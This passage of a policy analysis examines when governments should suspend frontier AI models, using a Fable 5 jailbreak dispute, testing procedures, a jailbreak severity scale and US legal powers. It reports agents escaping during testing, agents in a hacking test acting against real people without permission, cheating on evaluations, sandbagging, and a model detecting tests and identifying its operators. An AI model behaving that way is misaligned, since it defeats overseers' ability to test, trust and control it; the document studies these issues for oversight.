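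Even if rivals will catch up soon, an order can still be useful because it gives defenders more time. A US official said that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, possibly within a few weeks, according to an Axios report that Transformer relays. The delay only helps if defenders repair the flaws in the meantime; otherwise it just postpones the attacks. Krikorian writes that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws had been patched. He thinks the bottleneck is the number of people who can sort and fix flaws, which an order does not increase.

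The cost c should include this lost defensive work as well as lost sales and disruption to customers. It may also include delay in fixing the model. Rozenshtein points out that an export control on a model's weights could shut out foreign employees whom the developer needs to fix it.

### Testing before deciding

Officials can often test whether a danger is real before committing to a long suspension. Suppose the chance of a real danger is only 5 per cent, a suspension would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, and the other invented figures stay the same. Each day of suspension would then prevent an expected $2.25 million of harm but cost $5 million, so the suspension would fail the basic test. Suppose also that a three-day investigation would settle whether the danger is real. The table compares four courses of action over 30 days. It leaves out the cost of the investigation and the tenth of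 the harm that no order could prevent.

| Course | Expected preventable harm | Expected cost of suspension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 30 × $2.25m = $67.5m | None | $67.5m |
| Suspend for all 30 days | None | 30 × $5m = $150m | $150m |
| Suspend while testing, and continue only if the danger is real | None | 3 × $5m + 5% of 27 × $5m = $21.75m | $21.75m |
| Test with the model still available, and suspend only if the danger is real | 3 × $2.25m = $6.75m | 5% of 27 × $5m = $6.75m | $13.5m |

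Testing the model while it remains available is the cheapest option. It saves $54 million compared with doing nothing, so an investigation would be worth almost any realistic price.

The last two courses differ only during the three days of testing, when a suspension costs $15 million and leaving the model available risks $6.75 million. The basic test therefore also applies to suspending a model during an investigation. With these figures, suspension becomes the cheaper choice when the chance of a real danger passes about 11 per cent. At 20 per cent, suspending the model during testing costs $42 million in total, while leaving it available costs $54 million.

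The speed of the investigation matters just as much. Fable 5 was off the market for nineteen days. If the investigation in the example took that long, suspending the model in the meantime would cost $97.75 million, which is worse than doing nothing. A government that wants to suspend models on early evidence therefore needs testers who can start immediately.

### Open weights and catastrophic harm

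The ranking reverses if the developer is about to publish the model's weights. Testing after publication could not lead to an effective suspension, because no order can recall the copies. The expected loss over 30 days would be the full $67.5 million, the same as if the government had done nothing, and it would keep growing. Delaying publication for a three-day test would cost $21.75 million, and probably less, because nobody depends on the model yet.

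A small chance of catastrophe has the same effect. Suppose that, if the danger is real, there is also a one in 10,000 chance each day of a $10 trillion disaster. That adds $1 billion a day to h. Testing with the model still available would now cost an expected $148.5 million, while suspending it during the test would still cost $21.75 million. This reasoning may suit biological weapons. Amodei warns that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse.

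The same reasoning is easy to abuse. If the worst case has no limit, an official can justify any order, including a ban, by imagining a terrible enough result, however small its probability. Estimates of p therefore have to rest on evidence for a specific route to harm, such as a test showing that the model helps novices with a step that normally stops them. Where that evidence exists and the harm would be irreversible, a short delay is easy to defend, but a long one still needs the results of the test.

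### The objection that nobody knows the numbers

Officials will rarely know any of these quantities accurately, and a formula can make guesses look scientific. But they can use it without exact values by working out the probability at which an order would break even, which is c divided by h × s. In the first example this is about 11 per cent, so an official only has to judge whether the actual probability is clearly above or clearly below that. If it could be either, that is a good reason to test first.

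An official who leaves a model alone without making an estimate has still made a judgment about the danger, just without writing it down. Doing the calculation helps officials see which fact to check. In the Fable case, running the same tasks on other models was a quick way to learn whether a suspension could do much good.

Officials could still choose figures to fit a decision they have already made. This would be harder if they had to give written reasons and the developer could challenge them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would make the Commerce Secretary justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer asked for one, according to a summary from the Office of Representative Trahan (2026).

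### Conditions for an override

In practice, a government should override a release decision only when all of these conditions hold:

- There is specific evidence of a way the system could cause serious harm.
- The system adds substantially to what people can already do with other tools.
- The developer is unwilling or unable to fix the problem in time.
- The order would prevent much of the harm.
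- No milder remedy would work.

Officials can accept weaker evidence on the first two conditions when they order a short delay before an irreversible release, because an order could come too late if they waited for better evidence.

On the public evidence, the June order against Anthropic meets these conditions poorly. The Amazon report was specific, but Anthropic's tests cast serious doubt on the added risk, and it is unclear whether the company was unwilling to act. The government could also have tested the bypass before suspending the models, unless its classified information showed a much greater danger than the public evidence did.

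### Where the main proposals agree and differ

Amodei published his proposal on 10 June, two days before the government's order. It would treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party, either a government agency or a private evaluator authorised by the government. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks in these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism.

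According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), these ideas went far beyond anything that Washington was seriously considering. Anthropic (2026) filled in the details in its Advanced AI Framework. A government agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
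- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the model's safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests requiring the agency to go to court, with temporary measures available against imminent catastrophes. It also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

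Anthropic presents these limits as options that lawmakers could combine. Under the strictest combination, the government probably could not have issued the June order based on Amazon's report alone. Those limits would have protected Anthropic from a questionable suspension, but they would also leave officials with little power to respond to a serious danger discovered between formal evaluations.

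OpenAI also wants mandatory testing, but it would leave the final decision with the developer. Under its June proposal, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman urged lawmakers to reject a requirement for pre-release approval. Khan objects that this kind of evaluation could not really stop a release, and that the deadline would make it weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of giving the developer automatic permission.

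OpenAI's position became somewhat stricter after its agents escaped during testing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), calls for mandatory national safety requirements and shared standards for when development should slow or stop, but still does not propose giving government the power to block a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) notes that large developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, whereas a smaller company would need a new department to comply.

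Rozenshtein and the Center for American Progress are more concerned with how the government uses its power. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis for the June order plausible but criticises it as "standardless". If the government is going to switch models on and off, he wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, though he leaves open whether this should be a licensing system. The Center for American Progress accepts that the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It would require disclosure and judicial review, and might let Congress overturn an order.

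Opponents of any veto doubt that such limits would last. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute a month before the Fable order, Loesel (2026) argues that officials who control a release can demand concessions in return. A government might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel points to China, where the government gradually turned mandatory algorithm registration for companies into a licensing system that also enforces political orthodoxy. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, adds that strict safety rules could protect established developers from competition.

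The Chinese example is only a partial guide, because China's government already controlled political speech online before it began regulating AI. But the GPT-5.6 release shows that approval powers can grow in the United States too, since officials cleared individual customers less than a month after an executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. Loesel instead proposes that developers keep sharing models with CAISI voluntarily, which would give the government time to prepare for new threats. This works if the developer cooperates, but it does not address cases where testing reveals a serious danger and the developer decides to release the model anyway.

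## Checking the evidence when the developer knows more

The developer holds most of the facts needed to judge whether a danger is specific and how much risk a model adds. It has the model, the model's usage records and the engineers who built the safeguards. It also loses money if officials act. A government therefore needs a way to check a reported danger without just taking the word of either the developer or whoever reported it.

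### What officials lack

The first gap is access to the models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) lists CAISI's voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release.

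To judge a jailbreak, testers need the model with its safeguards on, to see whether the bypass works, and the same model with them off, to see what a complete bypass would unlock. An ordinary customer account does not give access to the second version, so testers have to get it from the developer.

Khan finds that US agencies also lack workable arrangements for security clearances and for sharing classified intelligence with the people who evaluate models. She thinks sharing this intelligence may be much harder than gathering it. A tester who understands a model's output may not be allowed to see the intelligence that shows why the output matters.

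Testing also takes a lot of computing power, because AI agents can do more when testers let them work for longer. The AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limits changes both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that the security company Palo Alto Networks spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code. An agency that can afford only a short test learns little if it finds nothing.

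Officials also need baselines, the results of earlier models on the same tasks. Without them, a tester can see that a model wrote an exploit but not whether earlier models could do the same. The AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on hacking tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Figures like these help officials estimate how long an order could keep a capability away from attackers.

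The disruption an order causes depends on how customers use the model, which officials know little about. Stamos said that withdrawing the older Claude Opus 4.8 would have caused serious outages around the world. Most companies cannot switch automatically to another provider, and those that can have rarely tested how well the substitute works. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, so few customers had built anything important on it. Even so, one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order and told the court that losing access was eroding its viability, according to Rasser. The developer can see how much each customer uses a model, but not always what stops working without it, so officials would have to ask hospitals, banks and other large users directly.

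### Staff and budgets

The two main government testers differ greatly in size.

| | CAISI (United States) | AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 30 (July 2026) | Roughly 100 (May 2026) |
| Funding | $10 million a year (November 2026) | £66 million a year, plus an additional £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Testing record | More than 40 evaluations by July 2026 | Dozens of vulnerabilities found in tests before release |
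| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CAISI's staff and evaluation figures come from Rasser, who also puts its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. The annual budget figure comes from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, which puts the budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The think tank IFP gives CAISI's operating budget as $15 million, so the exact amount is uncertain, but every estimate is small.

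The staff estimate for Britain is from The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The AI Security Institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the new funding. The institute still pays less than private companies, so it can lose staff to the developers it tests.

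CAISI's leadership is also unstable. One director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings. Such ties also make CAISI less useful as an independent check on an order that the White House itself wants.

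It is unclear how much CAISI still publishes. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office, dated 26 June, cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test findings. The Associated Press went too far when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped, because NIST, its parent institute, lists later work on the Chinese models GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. NIST also lists a draft guide to measuring added risk. Because all the models in this later work are Chinese, outsiders learn little from it about the American models that the government might restrict.

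### Checking a report in 72 hours

Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review for credible and urgent threats. Developers test their own models for months, but he argues that reviewers could work faster because they would check one specific claim, using baselines they already hold from routine testing before release. After 72 hours they would say whether the claim held up and could impose a temporary remedy. A full written decision would follow within 30 days.

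Testers would first reproduce the result. They would need the exact prompts, the model version, its settings and the number of attempts the original researchers made. The number of attempts matters because many jailbreaks work only some of the time. If a technique has a 10 per cent chance of working on each attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 35 per cent of the time. Testers would need 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

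Governments also have to examine what the model did rather than just count its successes. The AI Security Institute found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and cheating can make a model look more capable than it is.

The tests have to run on isolated computers, as a 2026 incident at the institute showed. During a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. Eastern Eye reports that the attempts caused no real-world harm. The institute acknowledged that it should not have given the agents unrestricted internet access without closer supervision. It halted some testing and suspended further tests of Anthropic's Mythos model. If a government depends on one testing body, a similar suspension could leave it unable to check a model when it needs to.

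The second step is to give the same tasks to older and rival models, with the same computing budget. If several of them succeed without a jailbreak, the jailbreak adds little on those tasks. Testers should then try the jailbreak on a much harder task. Stamos says the Amazon researchers did not claim to have made Fable 5 search a huge program for hours and combine the flaws it found into a complete attack, which Mythos does especially well. If the jailbreak worked on such a task and the rival models failed, that would be strong evidence of added risk.

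Testers would also measure how much skill an attacker needs. They could give the technique to an experienced security tester and a programmer with no security training, and have two similar people attempt the task without the model. With so few people, they could detect only a large difference. In biology, even a trial this small may be impossible, because a realistic one can require weeks of laboratory work. Officials would then have to rely on earlier trials of similar models.

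Officials should ask the developer for a fix as soon as they reproduce the problem, while the other tests continue. They should make the request in writing and include the prompts and outputs. A written request in June would have settled the dispute over whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. The developer should also search its records to see whether anyone else has used the technique.

When the developer has a fix, testers should try the original prompts, reworded versions of them, and ordinary requests that the model should answer. Even if a safeguard stops 99 per cent of attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. The developer therefore has to notice and suspend users who keep trying.

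The last step is to write down the finding, including the versions tested, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the comparisons and any disagreement among the testers. The developer should get as much of this record as secrecy allows. If the result is inconclusive, the record should include that, because officials under pressure to decide will be tempted to treat a failure to rule out danger as proof of danger.

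This approach suits a jailbreak of a model that officials have already tested, as in the Fable case. It would work less well for a new kind of capability, because there is no baseline. A centre with 30 staff also could not run many of these checks at once.

### Rating a jailbreak

Officials and developers also need a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic's draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), covers only hacking and uses four scores:

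- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of experts and could have severe consequences.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and prompting skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
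- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score.

The sum of the scores determines the level, which can be CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the model found a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no quick fix existed, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with others. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

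Suppose a researcher reports a one-paragraph jailbreak that makes a model look for flaws in online shop software. It works on dozens of shops and many kinds of flaw, so its breadth is high. Anyone can paste it in and get a working attack, so it is easy to weaponise. It is on a public forum, so it gets the full score for discoverability. But testers find that free scanning tools detect all the same flaws and produce the same attacks. The capability gain is therefore zero, which makes the jailbreak CJS-0 despite its three high scores.

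If the scanners and rival models had missed the flaws, the other three scores would have counted in full and the rating would have been much higher. The rating therefore depends most on the second step of the 72-hour check, which compares the model with other tools.

With the scale, both sides in June could have argued about something more precise than a "cyber weapon". But ratings still depend on judgment, and the draft is unclear in places. A technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, while one that is very easy to find gets the top score. A technique that a trusted researcher finds easily and reports in confidence would fit both descriptions. The scale also omits how many people use the model and the losses an order would cause, so a high rating does not by itself justify a suspension. Its main author is a developer whose products officials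 would rate with it, which is a good reason for a public body to take over the final version.

### Other sources of expertise

Governments could license private auditors to do some of this work, as several proposals suggest. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to refer imminent risks to the government. Auditors could pay higher salaries than a government agency and hire specialists faster. However, Khan notes that this industry would have to be built from scratch, and that with so few frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent. She also notes that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposal would check whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions justified. An auditor that depends on developers for its income also has a conflict of interest.

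Evaluators who work inside the companies can see much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

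These evaluators could answer many of an official's questions within hours because they already know the systems. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority to be on site, they have access because the company agreed to it. They may hesitate to recommend a suspension if they expect to need that access again.

Rival companies have skilled staff, computing power and often their own models for comparison. They may also have ordinary reasons to look for flaws. Stamos saw nothing wrong with Amazon's research because, as he points out, Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and shares responsibility for their security. But a rival can gain from a competitor's suspension, and it chooses which findings to pass on, so officials should treat its report as a reason to start testing. They should treat the developer's reply the same way, which is why Anthropic's comparison tests also needed to be repeated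 independently.

Independent specialists can respond quickly too. Within days of the June order, Stamos organised a group of cybersecurity leaders who publicly urged the government to reverse it. They could judge the public claims but not any classified evidence, and some, including Stamos, worked for companies that sell AI products.

Employees may know about a danger before anyone outside the company does, and they may know of problems the company has not written down. But their view can be partial, and they can lose their jobs or their shares for speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. Officials who want employees' evidence need a secure way to receive it, and they still have to test it.

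### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a crash investigator, all of these people are examining a system that may behave differently because it is being tested. The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

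Test environments can contain many clues about who is running the test. In an earlier experiment, the institute ran an AI agent in an isolated environment and took steps to hide where the agent was running. The agent still identified the institute and one of its human operators by name, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The model might also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss, although a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may take it less seriously.

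Whether a model suspected it was being tested matters most when officials want to know if an agent will act harmfully on its own initiative. To judge that, they need records from real use as well as tests, and those records usually belong to the developer. The model's suspicion matters less for a jailbreak report, which usually concerns what a person can get the model to do, because a working exploit is dangerous either way.

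### The Cruise suspension of 2023

A dispute between California and the robotaxi company Cruise shows what can go wrong when a regulator depends on a company's records. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's permits for driverless cars, could learn of the crash from police and witnesses. But Cruise held the car's video and sensor data showing how the car had behaved and why. The company met DMV officials the day after the crash. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown them video only up to the first stop, and that they had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. The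 DMV received its own copy on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The second reason mattered because officials could act on it without working out exactly what was wrong with the software.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its January 2024 report found that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise's representatives knew about the dragging but did not mention it. The firm did not find that they had intended to deceive regulators, but it criticised the company's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

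On this account, both sides could have described the meeting honestly. The DMV could have avoided the dispute by demanding a copy of the video and the car's data on the first day. Officials who investigate an AI model can avoid such disputes by collecting the prompts, outputs and logs instead of watching a demonstration.

Cruise stopped its driverless operations nationwide two days after the suspension and recalled 950 cars to update their software. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023. A year later the company admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition.

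## Powers the US government already has

No US statute specifically authorizes officials to approve or withdraw AI models. To override a release decision, they must use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as keeping weapons technology away from hostile states. Executive Order 14409 did not change this. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order cites no statute that could support mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme without such a statute.

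### The legal basis of the June letter

Export control is the fastest of these powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through regulations that cover software and technical information as well as goods.

BIS can privately impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an is-informed letter. These letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia received some in 2025, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes.

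The letter to Anthropic was much broader, covering every foreign person in the world. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. One department could therefore take two products off the market in an evening without anyone else in government having to agree.

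The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds the letter cited. One is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations (15 CFR 744.22). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, BIS can require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence use or user in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The regulation sets no standard of proof for the risk and does not require BIS to show its evidence. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a licence requirement is close to a ban.

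This legal ground does not fit the June letter well. A military-intelligence use is work on military equipment, such as development or repair, that supports an armed force's intelligence organisation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce did not explain which of these uses the models would enable, and that it restricted all foreign nationals under a rule about particular countries. Commerce could answer that the rule also covers diversion. A ban limited to users in China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Canada. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

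The other ground is 50 USC 4817, the part of the Act on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The text on GovInfo allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which is the best textual support for the letter. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies*, the Act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational". This gives Commerce room to include AI models.

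But section 4817 authorises controls on technology that the government has identified through a separate process, which must include a public comment period. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. A challenger could argue that Commerce skipped these steps. Commerce could reply that an interim control is useful only if it can come before a slow public process.

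The question about spread is difficult for AI software in any case. Cremean (2025) argues in a law journal article that export controls on AI software have limited effectiveness under these criteria, using the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a case study. Anthropic's finding that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the Amazon results supports this view.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

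Both grounds apply only if Anthropic was exporting something. Exporting includes sending an item out of the country and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* says a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives the technology or code in an oral or written exchange.

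Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone is not a release because it reveals nothing.

BIS has long taken a similar view of cloud computing. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that letting people use software remotely is not an export to them if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the industry relies heavily on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website at the end of June 2026. That January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. The bill would be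 largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power, but courts are wary of reading much into bills that have not become law.

Commerce could cite distillation in response, which means training one model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' capabilities this way. If enough answers can transfer a capability, access to the model gradually gives away part of what the weights contain.

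The rules on ordinary software weaken this argument. Programmers write human-readable source code, which is translated into object code for computers to run. People mostly cannot read object code, but an expert can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it, much as a rival can reconstruct some of a model's abilities from its answers. Even so, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines deemed exports to cover source code "but not object code". The Harvard essay argues by analogy that the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release.

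The analogy is imperfect because the exception for object code applies only to foreign people inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. Distillation may also be cheaper than reverse engineering a large program. But distillation requires many queries, so it is a better reason to limit mass querying than to stop a Canadian lawyer from asking Fable about a contract.

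Export controls might also apply to a model's answers, even if the model itself is not released. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that if a model wrote working attack code for a foreign user, the answer could be a controlled export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers such answers, whether a person or a machine produced them. On this view, the developer is the exporter because it decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so a developer could be liable even if a user jailbroke its model.

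The article also describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked plain questions of models from four leading US developers. Without any jailbreak, each model gave information on at least one category of military equipment that, in an expert's view, the separate arms-export rules would probably control. The testers did not check the information's accuracy by building the equipment, so the results are better evidence of a legal problem than of a military one.

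This theory has firmer support in the regulations, but it justifies a narrower order. Commerce restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build. Most of what people ask Fable has nothing to do with weapons. Rozenshtein writes that to justify banning every answer, Commerce would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous ones. The legal argument then depends on the same disputed facts as the policy argument.

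Commerce therefore went further than BIS's guidance allowed. A court might still have upheld the letter, because judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

### What an export order can reach

Export law gives Commerce no power over a release to Americans. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in June, but a developer that could would be able to obey the same letter and keep serving US citizens and permanent residents, including any criminals. Commerce's power to shut down a model will therefore shrink as developers get better at identifying their customers.

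The government can use this power on an unreleased model if foreign employees work on it. The power applies most clearly to employees who handle the weights, which are much easier to treat as controlled technology than a model's answers. The June letter covered Anthropic's foreign staff until Lutnick exempted them in a second letter on 26 June. Such an order can disrupt development but cannot directly stop US staff from continuing the work.

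The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put certain model weights on the public list of controlled items, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it, using a temporary category known as 0Y521. That would take longer than sending a letter, but it would apply to every developer, and developers would know in advance which models were covered.

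Some export rules apply without any letter. For more than 30 years, "catch-all" rules have forbidden anyone to export US software or technology knowing that it will help someone develop a missile or a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* argues that these rules already cover AI systems. They are useful when the developer knows what a particular customer is doing, but much less so when users are anonymous.

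A company has few ways to challenge an export order. Another section, 50 USC 4821, exempts decisions made under the Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that Congress never authorised anything like it. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that his letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

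### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Treasury uses it for most US sanctions, and an order can take effect the same day.

IEEPA covers transactions as well as exports, so officials would not have to show that answering a prompt releases technology. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. But unlike export law, IEEPA is limited by the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using it to control "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to use IEEPA to restrict the video app TikTok, partly because of the amendment.

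It is unclear whether a model counts as informational material, which IEEPA exempts. Its answers often resemble an article or a reference book, but a working exploit is closer to a tool. An order covering only exploit code might be lawful, whereas one covering every answer would conflict with the exemption. Like export control, IEEPA would leave the developer free to serve Americans.

Officials would also need a suitable emergency. According to the Harvard essay, the existing emergency that Executive Order 13873 declared in 2019 over threats to US communications technology fits poorly because it was aimed at imports from foreign adversaries. The president could declare a new emergency, but would have to explain how the release of an American product was a foreign threat.

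### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure the military got the supplies it needed. Under the Act, the president can make companies give priority to defence contracts and can collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock et al., 2024) ranks US government powers by how useful they would probably be for overseeing frontier AI, and puts the Defense Production Act first. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 executive order to make companies report how they trained and protected their largest models, along with the results of safety tests (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). President Trump rescinded the order in 2025.

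The Act is better suited to collecting information than to stopping a release. It is one of the few powers that cover unreleased models, and officials could use it to demand the prompts, logs and test results they need to check a reported danger. But Congress designed it to make companies produce things, and an order to withhold a product would do the opposite. According to an article in Lawfare, the Act is an unlikely basis for a stable system of review before release, and IEEPA and the Communications Act of 1934 are unsuitable because both would require stretched readings that courts would probably reject.

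### Consumer protection and product safety

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. For example, it is deceptive for a developer to advertise a safeguard that it knows does not work. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The unfairness standard resembles the cost test for an override, because the FTC has to weigh a product's harm against its benefits.

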